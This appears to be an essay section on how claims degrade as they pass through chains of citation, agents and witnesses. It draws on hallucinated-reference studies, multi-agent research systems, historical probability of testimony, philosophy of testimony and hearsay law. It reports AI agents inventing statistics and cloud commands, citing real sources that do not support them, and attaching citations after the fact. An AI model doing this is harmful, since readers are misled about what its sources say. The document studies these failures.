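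Databases can also hold entries for papers that don't exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences and found 295 with at least one reference that matched no work, or that differed from the nearest match in two or more important details. Of these, 20 appeared in 2024 and 275 in 2025. One reference named a 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. No such paper exists, but Google Scholar listed it and at least two papers cited it. In another case, a wrong identifier for a real work spread to hundreds of later citations.

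A false reference can appear to be confirmed after a few steps. A model produces it, and an author in a hurry pastes it into a manuscript. The reviewers probably miss it, since 23 of the 30 reviewers surveyed by Xu and colleagues said they do not check references thoroughly. After publication, a database creates an entry for the nonexistent work from the paper's reference list. The next author searches for the reference and finds this entry, perhaps with a citation count, but the entry is only a copy of the false reference. If that author cites it too, the count rises and the reference looks more credible to the next person who searches for it.

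Each step has happened somewhere, but nobody has documented all of them for a single reference. Sakai and colleagues, for example, do not show how the paper on attack prompts got into Google Scholar. An entry without a paper is not necessarily fabricated. Xu and colleagues found a 2018 article on hardware security that existed only in Google Scholar's citation records, and they suspect that its authors were citing an internal or restricted document. An AI agent that takes its references from such a database can make the same mistake as the careful author, and Sakai and colleagues warn that agents could multiply these errors.

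### Errors passed between agents

Agents inside a research system also copy claims from one another. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors back from finished reports by comparing each agent's sentence with the material that agent had received.

The comparison can reveal four kinds of mistake. The agent may have written something its material does not support, which is labeled hallucination. It may also have relied on material that had no citation, dropped a citation the material did have, or kept too few citations to cover the claim. The table shows where errors were found in twenty reports from each system. "Supported" is the share of claims with adequate citations, among those that needed a citation.

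| System | Supported | Errors from the orchestrator | Errors from other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | reporter 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | none |

AI-Q also has a planner, which outlines the report. None of the errors counted against the planner, although 22% of its own sampled sentences contained mistakes. The scoring rules may help explain this. The planner usually writes without citations, by design, so an orchestrator that repeats one of its claims is at fault for relying on uncited material.

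In about 70% of its mistakes, AI-Q's orchestrator kept the claim intact but mishandled the citation. In one case, a researcher agent had cited Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders for a statement about keeping the company's major holdings. The orchestrator paraphrased the statement accurately but left out the letter. In TrajectoryKit's reports, by contrast, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source. TrajectoryKit runs every agent on one small model, gpt-oss-20b, while AI-Q's orchestrator runs on the much stronger GPT-5.2, so the difference may be due more to the models than to how the agents are arranged.

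Some errors became harder to spot as they were passed on. A researcher agent in AI-Q invented a procedure, with commands, for scheduling changes in the size of a computer cluster on Google's cloud service, and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark that the service offers scheduled limits, and kept the citation. A user could have tried the commands and seen them fail, but the vague version gives a reader much less to test. Unlike the overstated conclusions that SmoothScore measures, this claim became weaker but was still false.

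In another chain, a researcher agent took figures on pension funds' infrastructure investments from several documents but cited them all to an OECD survey that did not support them. The orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation. Its sentence matched the note it had received, so only a check of the researcher's source material could reveal the mistake.

Hirsch and colleagues also added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations. The supported share rose by about five points, roughly the same gain as from giving the orchestrator single-document snippets. The orchestrator's share of the remaining errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher's rose to 23.0%. The researcher agents did not necessarily get worse, since their share grows whenever the orchestrator makes fewer mistakes.

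## Does a chain of testimony pass on knowledge?

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for anything one person tells another, in speech or in writing. Most accept that a person can learn from it. They disagree about how much support a claim loses when it passes through many people, and about whether a person can come to know something by being told it by someone who does not know it.

### Locke's copy of a copy

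The idea that testimony weakens with distance owes much to the English courts. John Locke explains in *Of the Degrees of Assent*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), that the courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of a copy, however credible the witnesses who vouched for it. Locke thought the rule applied to testimony in general. He thought a credible man's report of what he knows is good proof, a second man's repetition of that report is weaker, and a third man's repetition of the second is weaker still.

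Locke made two claims here, and one can be true without the other. One is that repetition adds nothing, because "no probability can rise higher than its first original". If a single witness reported something, it becomes no more likely when hundreds of later writers cite him one after another. Locke was arguing against people who trusted old opinions because so many authors had repeated them. The muscle-disease literature that Greenberg studied is a modern case. Locke's claim holds even if every writer copies perfectly, because copying a guess accurately adds no evidence for it.

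Locke also held that each retelling takes something away. Whether it does depends on how people retell things, and he lists passion, self-interest, carelessness and misunderstanding as reasons why one writer misquotes another. He doesn't say how much is lost each time. He was not a skeptic about history, and in the same chapter he writes that nobody can doubt that Julius Caesar lived and defeated Pompey, because credible historians report it and none contradicts them.

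### Two calculations from 1699

Ten years later, two writers tried to calculate the loss. The mathematician John Craig wanted to know how long the evidence for the life of Christ would last. His Latin book came out in French translation in 2011 as *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne*. He starts with x, the amount of belief that an eyewitness passes on by word of mouth. Each further witness subtracts x/10. Time subtracts x/100 over the first fifty years, and this loss grows with the square of the time. With four original witnesses and one further witness every fifty years, belief in a purely spoken tradition falls to zero after about 800 years.

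A written account stays credible longer in Craig's scheme. Its credibility starts at 10x for each author, a copy lasts 200 years, and each new copy reduces its credibility by only x/100. On these figures, the written history of Christ stops being credible 3,150 years after his birth, and Craig concluded that Christ must return before then.

Copying has almost no effect on that date. The four authors together contribute 40x, and recopying removes only about 0.15x over the whole period. The rest of the loss comes from the penalty for time, which Craig assumed and did not measure, so we can learn very little about hops from his date.

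Subtraction is also an odd way to treat probabilities, but the historian of statistics Stephen Stigler found a way to make sense of it. According to MacTutor's *John Craig*, Stigler takes Craig's "probability" to be the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the surviving testimony if the event happened divided by its probability if the event did not. On that reading, a value of zero means the testimony no longer favors either side. MacTutor also gives Craig's date as 3144, while Craig gives it as 3,150 years after the birth of Christ. The difference may be a correction for the year of Christ's birth or the kind of error Locke warned about.

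The other calculation of 1699 multiplies instead of subtracting. *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* appeared anonymously in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, and scholars now attribute it to the clergyman George Hooper. It compares a retold report to money payable in the future. At 6% interest, a sum due in a year is worth 100/106 of its face value today, and a sum due in twelve years is worth about half. Likewise, if each reporter passes on 100/106 of the certainty he received, about half is left after twelve reporters. If each passes on 100/101, it takes 70 reporters to reach half, and if each passes on 1,000/1,001, it takes 695.

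Hooper thought 100/106 might be too generous for a spoken tradition handed on every twenty years. For written copies he suggested 100/101 for each century or two, so certainty would take at least 7,000 years to fall by half. He did not measure these rates either, but his rule for combining them is still standard.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If each of the n hops in a chain of testimony is right with probability r, and errors are independent, the chance that every hop is right is r^n. With r = 0.95, that chance is 0.774 for five hops and 0.358 for twenty.

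The chance that no hop fails is slightly lower than the chance that the last statement is right, because errors can cancel out. Suppose there are only two possible messages, such as "the drug worked" and "the drug did not work", and that an error flips one into the other. Let y be the chance that the message is right so far. After the next hop it is right if it was right already and passed on correctly, or if it was wrong and the new error flipped it back:

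new y = r × y + (1 − r) × (1 − y)

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that each hop multiplies the distance between y and one half by 2r − 1. A message that starts out certainly right is therefore still right after n hops with probability:

(1 + (2r − 1)^n) / 2

For r = 0.95 and five hops, this is 0.795. That is 0.021 higher than r^n because it includes chains in which two or four errors canceled out. After twenty hops it is 0.561, only slightly better than a coin toss.

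Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, derived both results from a single formula. In this chapter from the 1820 edition of his treatise on probability, a chain of witnesses passes on the number of a ticket drawn from an urn. A witness who gets it wrong may name any of the other tickets. If m is the number of tickets, the chance that the last witness names the right one is:

1/m + (1 − 1/m) × ((m × r − 1) / (m − 1))^n

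With two tickets, this becomes the formula for flipped messages. As the number of tickets grows, it approaches r^n, because a second error almost never lands back on the right ticket. These are the values for r = 0.95:

| Possible messages | 5 hops | 20 hops | Endless chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.795 | 0.561 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.776 | 0.387 | 0.1 |
| Unlimited (r^n) | 0.774 | 0.358 | 0 |

The last column is the chance of guessing the right message with no testimony. A very long chain therefore leaves the hearer no better informed than before, though it doesn't make the claim false. Laplace thought that printing could slow this decline but never stop it. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, a popular account published in English in 1902, he compared the decline to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass. He calculated that a chain of twenty witnesses, each right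 nine times in ten, leaves a probability of less than one in eight that the claim is true, and he complained that historians paid too little attention to this.

All these figures apply when every message is equally likely beforehand, and reports of surprising claims are less likely to be true. Laplace considered a witness who reports that a white ball was drawn from an urn where all the other balls are black. With 100 balls and a witness who is right 95% of the time, the report is only 16% likely to be true, because mistakes about the many black balls outnumber correct reports of the white one. If the report arrives through five hops that are each 95% reliable, the figure drops to about 4%.

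Estimating r for a particular report is also hard. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony*, a paper on David Hume's theory of testimony, gives the example of someone who knows that most reports are true and then reads one about NATO bombing in Kosovo. War reports may be less reliable than most, so the general rate doesn't establish how reliable this one is. Narrowing the category helps until it contains only the report in question, which leaves no other reports from which to calculate a rate.

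### Printers, copyists and checks

Hume considered the argument from distance in the section *Of Unphilosophical Probability* of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), reproduced by Standard Ebooks. It was a problem for his own theory that belief is a kind of liveliness an idea gets from an original impression, and that some of this liveliness fades at each step of an argument. Every fact of ancient history reaches the present through an enormous number of steps, so on this theory belief in Julius Caesar ought to have faded by now. Hume thought it absurd that this belief would fade as long as people go on printing books.

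He answered that the steps are all of one kind. One edition passes into another, each depends on the honesty of printers and copyists, and "after we know one we know all of them". The mind moves easily along such a chain without weighing each link separately, so the belief survives.

Hume's reply is a weaker defense of history than it looks. It explains why people keep believing but doesn't show that they should. Even when the links are alike, r^n still falls as the chain grows, and twenty links at 0.95 leave only 0.358. Hume also assumes that the evidence amounts to "an entire proof" at the start, and he concedes that if each link were only probable, any tradition would eventually lose all its force. His reply works when r is so close to 1 that the loss doesn't matter.

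Printed copies often meet that condition. At r = 0.999, the chance that twenty hops all succeed is 0.980. Hooper also noticed that many copying errors are harmless. A copy of a long text will probably contain a wrong letter somewhere, but it is much less likely to contain an error that changes the meaning, and less likely still to contain one in the passage that matters. A retold claim lacks this protection because the person retelling it rewords that very passage.

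This is why a single r fits AI research systems poorly. Hirsch and colleagues found that in AI-Q, merged summaries contained mistakes far more often than single-document snippets. A chain with one merged summary may be less reliable than a chain of ten exact copies, so a reader learns little from counting hops without knowing what happened at each one.

Checks against the origin break the formulas' assumptions in a different way, because the formulas describe people who know only what the last person told them. Someone who goes back to the origin can correct a mistake from any earlier hop, and the chain restarts from that point. Even imperfect checks make a large difference. If each hop is right 95% of the time and a check at each hop catches four errors in five, r rises to 0.99 and the figure for twenty hops rises from 0.358 to 0.818. A system that cites a page without opening it cannot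 make that correction, even though the page may be easy to open.

The formula for two messages can also be too optimistic, because it allows a later error to undo an earlier one. When authors citing the 1980 letter on addiction left out the hospital setting, a later author who left out something else did not restore it. Lost conditions only accumulate, so r^n is the better guide to them.

C. A. J. Coady returned to the old argument in *Testimony* (1992), the book that did most to revive philosophers' interest in the subject. Caraway (1994), in her review *Testimony*, reports that Coady treats Locke's claim as a paradox, because it leads to the "eventual disappearance of history". Coady also defines everyday testimony more loosely than the courts do. The speaker must offer a statement as evidence, have the competence or authority to make it truly, and direct it to people who need evidence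 on an open question. English law normally requires first-hand knowledge, but Coady does not, so a retold claim can still be testimony. An intermediary must still have the competence or authority to make the statement, however. A newspaper may have the authority to state what a hospital announced but not to state that the drug works.

### Can a hearer know what the speaker does not?

The formulas estimate how likely a claim is to be right after n hops, but a belief can be probably true without being knowledge. Plato thought testimony never passes on knowledge. In *How do I know?*, Burnyeat recalls Plato's example of a jury that convicts the right man after hearing the witnesses. According to Plato, the jurors still don't know he did it, because "only an eyewitness could know". Locke was nearly as strict about philosophy and science, and wrote that other men's opinions make us no more knowing,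 even when they happen to be true.

This would rule out almost everything people think they know about history. Coady argued instead that testimony is as basic a source of knowledge as perception and memory, since nobody checks more than a fraction of what they are told and everyone has to trust some reports to learn a language. Most philosophers now accept that people can know things second-hand, but disagree about when.

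Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) compares testimony to memory. A person who remembers a theorem she proved last week has no new evidence for it, but her memory preserves her original justification. Burge thought testimony can similarly preserve a speaker's justification for a hearer, and that hearers may accept what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to. On this view, a speaker cannot pass on knowledge they don't have, which philosophers often compare to being handed an empty bucket in a line of people passing water.

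Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, in *Learning from Words* (2008), is a schoolteacher who is a devout creationist but thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. Lackey argues that the children now know this, although their teacher does not, because she doesn't believe it. For Lackey, what matters is that the speaker's statements are reliable, and the teacher's are reliable because she bases them on good sources.

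A defender of transmission can reply that the biologists knew it and the teacher merely passed on their knowledge to the class. That saves part of the theory but weakens it, since only someone earlier in the chain, not every speaker, has to have the knowledge. Peter Graham designed a variant to block this weaker version too. In his example, the creationist teacher discovers a fossil that shows something previously unknown about human ancestors. The teacher doesn't accept what it shows but reports it to the class anyway. If the children learn it from this report, they are the first to know it.

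The defender can also deny that the children know. The teacher thinks she is telling them something false, and if she ever taught what she believes, they would hear the opposite. Lackey can answer that the teacher's sense of duty is stable, so this is not a serious possibility. How convincing that is depends on how firmly the teacher would stick to the syllabus, which the example doesn't settle. A third reply is that the children rely partly on the school, which checks what its teachers say, so their knowledge doesn't depend on her word alone. This seems right about real schools, but Lackey could describe a class too young to know how schools work.

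Lackey also denies that a speaker's knowledge is enough to give a listener knowledge. Suppose a man knows that a bridge is open, but he wants company on the road and would have said it was open whatever he had seen. A traveler who believes him is right by luck. A defender of transmission could say that the traveler does know, as long as the man showed no sign of being willing to lie, but this is an uncomfortable claim because the traveler would have believed him just as easily if the bridge had been closed.

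The two views give different verdicts on an unreliable intermediary that happens to report a sound origin correctly. In these examples the hospital's trial is sound, the intermediary reports it correctly, and the reader has no reason for suspicion:

| Intermediary | If the speaker must know | If the statement must be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter who usually garbles trials but understood this one | Reader can know | Reader cannot know |
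| A reporter who distrusts the trial but always reports trials accurately | Reader cannot know | Reader can know |
| A program that often merges figures but got this one right | Reader cannot know | Reader cannot know |
| A program that copies the trial's own words exactly | Reader can know, because the program is only a channel | Reader can know |

The last row relies on treating the program like a telephone line, which carries a speaker's words without being a speaker. That comparison works for an exact quotation but is much harder to defend for a program that reads three articles and writes its own sentence. On either view, a sound origin doesn't help if the intermediary is like the program in the third row. An answer that credits only the trial leaves out the intermediary on which the reader's knowledge depends.

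### Referring a challenge to the speaker

Sanford Goldberg and Benjamin McMyler have pointed out that a hearer may refer a challenge to the person who told them the claim. Suppose Ann tells Ben that the museum closes at five, and Carla says it closes at six. Ben can answer, "Ann told me, so ask her," because Ann took on some responsibility for the claim by telling him. If Ben had worked out the closing time from seeing the guards lock a door, he would have to defend the conclusion himself. McMyler, in *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* (2011), takes this right to refer a challenge as a mark of learning by testimony, as opposed to using somebody's words as one more piece of evidence.

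In a longer chain, each speaker can properly refer a challenge only to the person who told them. If Dev told Ann the closing time, Ann told Ben, and Ben told Carla, then Ben can send Carla to Ann, and Ann can send her on to Dev. Ben can't properly send Carla straight to Dev, because Dev never told him anything. Dev may have said "five on Sundays", and if Ann repeated only "five", only she can explain why she left out the rest.

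A citation does the same job in writing: it identifies who supplied the claim and who can answer for it. When an AI system takes a claim from a newspaper but cites only the hospital's trial, it sends anyone who challenges the claim to the hospital, which didn't supply it. The hospital can defend its trial, but it can't explain why the newspaper left out a subgroup, and the newspaper never hears the objection. The Damasio note is a clear example, since the claim about courage came from Alicia's synthesis.

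Citing only the newspaper does less damage on this view. A reader who doubts the claim can challenge the newspaper that supplied it and, if the newspaper names the hospital, take the challenge there. If the newspaper names no source, the reader can't take the challenge any further.

A post-rationalized citation is one that a model attaches to an answer it already had. A reader who follows it finds good support for the claim, but only by luck, because the model did not get the answer from the cited document. Checking the document therefore doesn't show why the model gave that answer, or whether it would have given the same answer if that answer were false.

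This is difficult to apply to documents, because they can't be asked anything and their authors may be dead or may never reply to readers. The idea survives in a weaker form, since readers can still check some challenges against a published trial's data and methods, and a newspaper can issue a correction. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) offers an alternative that needs no responsible speaker. It defines a claim as *answerable* to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect whether a system makes, keeps or withdraws the claim. For example, "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable if it comes from a calibrated instrument with logs and standard weights, but weakly answerable, even if it is true, if it comes from a model that has merely learned that such numbers fit such sentences.

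Reynolds applies this to citations too. A model that produces a plausible citation purely from patterns in text may be right, but that process gives little reason to think so. Retrieval can help by giving the system a current document to compare its sentence with, but only if something makes the comparison. For second-hand citation, this test is more practical than asking who took responsibility, because a developer can check whether a correction to the newspaper article would change the answer.

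### Does a language model testify?

If a reader may refer challenges to a claim back to the speaker who made it, it matters whether a model counts as a speaker. That depends partly on how testimony is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* starts from assertion, in which a speaker presents something as true and normally expresses a belief. This is hard to apply to a system that may have no beliefs. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony* instead defines testimony from the recipient's side, as a statement that someone takes as information about a matter they want to know about. Someone who reads another person's private conference notes to find out what happened is using them as testimony, even if the notes were written only as a reminder. By that standard, any model's answer is testimony for a user who relies on it.

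Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller gave an influential negative answer in 2020. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite them among the scholars who deny that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions as humans do. Freiman and Miller classed machine output as *quasi-testimony*, meaning that it resembles a person's statement and people receive it in much the same way, rather than as just another instrument reading, like a thermometer's. Freiman has since criticized the standard theories as too human-centered and argued for a separate concept of AI testimony. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, set the question of belief aside. They argue that what matters for safety is how these systems affect what people know, and that a system can produce justified outputs if it reliably tracks the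 truth, which is close to Lackey's view of the teacher.

The output may also be *derivative testimony*. On this view, the sources' writers testify and the model passes on what they said. This fits retrieval well when the model quotes or closely paraphrases one document, and it explains why the citation matters so much, since the cited author is the only real speaker. It fits badly when the model combines several documents into a conclusion that none of their authors reached. And when an agent in TrajectoryKit invents a statistic and attaches a real source to it, nobody has testified to the statistic.

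Quentin Ruyant goes further in a 2026 paper, which Reynolds summarizes as saying that language models represent a class of appropriate things to write rather than the world. If that is right, a model's answer has something in common with fiction. A historical novel may contain many true sentences about Napoleon, and a reader can learn from them after checking, but the novelist has not vouched for any particular one. A citation in the model's answer would then be part of the composition, like a footnote in a novel, with no special standing. It might or might not lead to a real book that supports the claim.

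The experiments described earlier give mixed support to this comparison. Khan and Bhuyan could change a model's citation by planting a few words, which is roughly what one would expect if the model were choosing a citation that looked appropriate. But the models that Abbas and colleagues tested seldom kept an answer from memory when the retrieved text contradicted it. For most claims the text affected the answer, which is the least that derivative testimony requires. Neither experiment shows whether a model has beliefs or intentions, so we can't tell from them whether it testifies in Freiman and Miller's sense.

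Which view is right affects what a reader can do with an answer that has no citation. If the model testifies, the reader can at least hold it to what it said, and perhaps ask for its reasons. But if it only passes on testimony, the reader can't tell who made an uncited claim, and can only take a challenge to the company that runs the system.

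## Why do courts restrict retold statements, and what carries over to AI answers?

Courts restrict retold statements because nobody at the trial can question the person who made them. Suppose a bystander tells a friend that a car ran a red light, and the friend repeats this in court. The lawyers can ask the friend what he heard, but they can't ask the bystander whether a truck was blocking her view. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which have governed such statements in American federal courts since 1975, include a rule for statements that pass through several people.

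### The rule and the reasons for it

Under Rule 602, witnesses can testify only to what they know personally. Rule 801, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), defines *hearsay* as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Rule 802, in the text Indiana University provides, bars hearsay unless another rule or a federal statute allows it.

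The legal scholar Edmund Morgan analyzed the reasons for restricting retold statements in *Hearsay Dangers and the Application of the Hearsay Concept* (1948). Anyone who relies on another person's statement runs four risks: ambiguity, insincerity, faulty memory and faulty perception. A bystander who describes a traffic light may have meant a different light, or she may be protecting a friend. She may have confused two evenings, or had the sun in her eyes. The committee that drafted the federal rules of evidence cited Morgan but listed only perception, memory and narration, and treated sincerity as an aspect of all three.

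In *Triangulating Hearsay* (1974), Laurence Tribe arranged the four dangers in a triangle whose corners are what the speaker said, what she believed and what happened. A listener who infers her belief from her words can go wrong through ambiguity or insincerity. The step from her belief to the event fails if she saw or remembered it badly.

A friend who repeats a bystander's story in court may have misheard her. But he testifies under oath, in front of the jury and subject to cross-examination, the three conditions that the drafting committee considered ideal. These conditions test his account of what she said, but not her account of what happened. With an AI answer, nobody in the chain has been cross-examined, and the program that wrote the sentence may add mistakes of its own.

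The committee was cautious about how well cross-examination works. It quoted John Henry Wigmore's description of the practice as the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but called the idea that cross-examination exposes errors a "belief, or perhaps hope".

### What the exceptions rely on

Nobody wants to exclude all hearsay, the committee noted, because some of it is better than live testimony and the alternative is often no evidence at all. The exceptions in Rule 803 apply whether or not the speaker could come to court. Rule 804 adds exceptions for speakers who are unavailable, for example because they have died. Most of them rely on some circumstance that makes one or two of the four dangers less likely:

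| Exception | Reason for trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description of an event during it or immediately after (803(1)) | Little time to forget or invent | The speaker may have seen it badly |
| Statement under the stress of a startling event (803(2)) | Little chance to make up a lie | Shock may distort what the speaker noticed |
| Statement for medical diagnosis or treatment (803(4)) | Patients want the right treatment | Patients may be wrong about the cause |
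| Record of a regular activity (803(6)) | Routine and checking make for accuracy | The information may come from outside the routine |
| Statement about the cause of one's own expected death (804(b)(2)) | The dying supposedly have no reason to lie | The speaker may be confused |
| Statement against one's own interest (804(b)(3)) | People seldom admit damaging things they think are false | The belief may be mistaken |

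Thomson Reuters' *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* (2018) gives the wording of the first two. Several of the reasons in the table are guesses about human nature that judges adopted long before psychologists could test them. Still, it helps to name the danger that a circumstance reduces. For example, a newspaper that copies a hospital's press release word for word avoids misquoting it, but the hospital may have misread its own data.

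Rule 807 covers trustworthy statements that fit no listed exception. The court judges trustworthiness from all the circumstances, including any corroboration, and the statement must be better evidence on the point than anything else the party could obtain with reasonable effort. When Congress first adopted this exception, it required the party to tell the other side the speaker's name and address, according to the history printed with *Rule 804*. A citation that names the right speaker gives a reader much the same information.

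The "reasonable effort" condition would be demanding for a search system. A lawyer may have to find a witness who has moved abroad, but an AI system that has a snippet of a page can often open the whole page with little effort. By that standard, a snippet is a poor substitute for an article the system could have read, as is the article for an open-access trial report.

### The patient and the red light

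Courts admit a patient's statements to a doctor under Rule 803(4), but only as far as they matter for treatment. *§ 33.08 Medical Treatment-Diagnosis*, a section of a legal textbook, quotes the drafting committee's example. A court would admit a patient's statement that a car struck him but not his statement that the driver went through a red light. The patient has a reason to say accurately how he was injured, because the doctor needs to know that to treat him. That reason doesn't extend to whose fault it was, which the doctor doesn't need to know.

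Now suppose the patient tells a nurse, "A car ran a red light and hit me," and she writes this in his chart. He later sues the driver and offers the chart as evidence. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805*, the state's version of the federal rule, treats a nurse's note of a patient's words as two hearsay statements, the patient's and the nurse's. Under Rule 805, each needs its own exception:

| Part of the entry | Patient to nurse | Nurse to chart | Ruling |
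|---|---|---|---|
| A car hit the patient | 803(4), medical treatment | 803(6), regular record | The court admits it |
| The car ran a red light | No exception | 803(6), regular record | The court excludes it |

Even if the nurse recorded both halves of the sentence perfectly, the chart shows only what the patient told her. It gives no reason to trust him about the light. If he had instead shouted about the light to a passer-by seconds after the crash, the exception for startling events might have covered his statement. If an ambulance driver had relayed his words to the nurse, the party offering the chart would have to justify a third statement too.

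In *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay*, the federal committee gives the example of a hospital record that states a patient's age based on information from his wife. She isn't part of the hospital's routine, so her information needs a separate hearsay exception. In *Kay et al v. Lamar Advertising of South Dakota, Inc et al* (2009), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota, nobody had shown who originally made a statement in a business record, or that the person had made it in a routine, business manner. The judge quoted the committee's phrase for this situation, "an essential link is broken", and found that the usual reasons for trusting such records were absent.

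A reason for trust covers only a particular claim at a particular hop, which is probably the most useful idea an AI system could borrow from hearsay law. A hospital's press office has good reason to be accurate about how many patients took part in a trial, because the hospital counted them. It has much less reason to be accurate about whether the drug beats a competing drug that the hospital never tested. A program that gives the hospital's website one reliability score will treat both claims alike. This limit also applies when one agent in a research system copies another's note.

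Rule 805 sets a minimum standard for each hop in a chain but does not limit the number of hops. Every hop in a twenty-hop chain could meet that standard even though the small risks of error add up. Courts leave that accumulated risk to whoever weighs the evidence. An AI system that borrows the rule would have to assess the chain as a whole as well as each hop.

### "The newspaper reports that"

Whether a statement is hearsay depends on what a party uses it to prove. In one case cited in the U.S. Government Publishing Office edition, a car dealer accused General Motors of canceling its franchise because the dealer wouldn't finance sales through an affiliated company. General Motors offered customers' letters complaining about the dealer. The letters could explain the cancellation even if every complaint was unfounded, so they weren't hearsay for that purpose. They would have been hearsay if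 General Motors had used them to prove that the dealer treated its customers badly.

An answer can make the same distinction. "The newspaper reports that the drug cut relapses by a third" is true if the newspaper printed that, and a system that has retrieved the article has direct evidence that it did. "The drug cut relapses by a third" also depends on whether the hospital measured the effect properly and the reporter understood it.

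The committee's note to Rule 602 makes the same distinction. A witness who heard the bystander has personal knowledge that she made the statement, though the hearsay rule may still exclude it. He has no personal knowledge of the traffic light, so he can't testify about it. An AI system that drops "the newspaper reports" is like a witness who swears the light was red because someone told him so. One that cites the trial after reading only the newspaper is more like a witness who heard the story from a neighbor but testifies that he heard it from the bystander.

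However, adding "the newspaper reports" doesn't make the claim about the drug more likely to be true. Someone who asks whether the drug works will usually treat the newspaper's report as evidence about the drug, so all four dangers still apply.

The Supreme Court addressed a similar argument in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), which Judge Jesse Furman describes in a report to the federal judiciary's rules committee (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). A forensic expert had told the jury what another analyst, who didn't testify, had recorded about a drug test. The prosecution argued that this merely explained the basis of the expert's opinion. The Court held that it violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses. The absent analyst's statements could support the opinion only if they were true, so the jury was in effect relying on their truth.

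The attribution itself may also be wrong if the system has seen only a search snippet of the article or another agent's note about it.

### Exclude hearsay or weigh it?

The drafting committee considered two more permissive schemes. One would have admitted all hearsay. The other, which the law professor Jack Weinstein favored, would have required judges to weigh each statement's value against the risk of prejudice, with advance notice to the other side. The committee rejected the second scheme because it would give judges too much discretion and make it hard for lawyers to predict which statements they could use. It acknowledged that critics found the traditional scheme bulky and poor at separating good hearsay from bad.

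In his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), Jeremy Bentham argued that courts should admit hearsay. He agreed that it was inferior evidence, but thought courts that refused it would often decide with less information than they could have had. He wanted courts to call the original speaker wherever possible without excessive expense or delay, and otherwise to accept the retold version and give it less weight. His argument assumes that people who know a statement is second-hand will discount it by roughly the right amount.

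Courts in continental Europe generally work more as Bentham wanted. In a German criminal trial, a witness may repeat what someone else said, and the court decides how much weight to give it. But the court must normally hear an eyewitness instead of reading out a record of their account. If a police officer relays the words of an anonymous informant, the higher courts require other important evidence before a conviction. German judges also explain in writing how they weighed the evidence, so an appeal court can look for mistakes, whereas American juries ordinarily give no reasons.

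England abolished the exclusion of hearsay in civil cases with the Civil Evidence Act 1995, which lists what courts should consider instead. They should ask whether the party could reasonably have produced the original speaker, whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the event, whether it has passed through several people, whether it is an edited account, and whether anyone involved had a motive to mislead. Nearly all of these questions also make sense for a newspaper article found by a search.

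Psychologists have tested Bentham's assumption on mock jurors, with mixed results. Landsman and Rakos (1991) varied the strength of the hearsay in a simulated criminal case and found no significant effect on verdicts, although the strength of the other evidence did have one. Miene, Park and Borgida (1992) found that mock jurors gave a second-hand account less weight than an eyewitness's. Both results count against the fear that jurors accept hearsay uncritically. But in a simulated child abuse case, Golding and colleagues (1997) found that people were about as likely to believe an adult who repeated the child's account as to believe the child.

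The participants knew that nobody would go to prison, so real jurors may be more careful. A bigger problem is that jurors who discount hearsay may do so incorrectly, for example by ignoring a reliable hospital record because it is second-hand.

American law has recently become more permissive about one kind of retold statement. Juries could generally treat a witness's earlier, contradictory statement as evidence of what happened only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury in a formal proceeding. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered an amendment to Rule 801, effective December 1, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*, the amendment takes all such statements out of the hearsay category, as long as the witness testifies. The reason, according to a draft committee note on the American Association for Justice (2024)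 website, is that lawyers can cross-examine the witness about the earlier statement when the witness testifies, even though nobody could when it was made. A search system makes a similar delayed check when it begins with a newspaper article and then opens the trial report.

### Reasons that stay in the courtroom

Several reasons for excluding hearsay have little to do with whether it is true. In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment gives defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them, partly as a matter of fairness. This concern doesn't apply when a user asks about relapse rates, because nobody is accused of anything. Some of it does apply when an answer repeats an accusation against a named person, who may never learn of it. Courts also need predictable rulings so that lawyers can prepare for trial, but this reason doesn't carry over to a search system, which has no opposing lawyers.

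An AI system can't require cross-examination of its sources, because documents can't be cross-examined and it would have almost nothing left to cite. It can still look for contradictions, open the cited page and compare a figure with the published data. For a claim about a clinical trial, reading the trial's published paper may be a better test than questioning the reporter who described it.

The worry about juries applies only partly to AI answers. A jury hears a statement once and can't investigate it, while a search system can keep looking and can show the user how uncertain a claim is. But the model is in the jury's position when it reads retrieved text. If it treats a report that someone said something as equivalent to a finding, there is a case for keeping weak reports out of its prompt.

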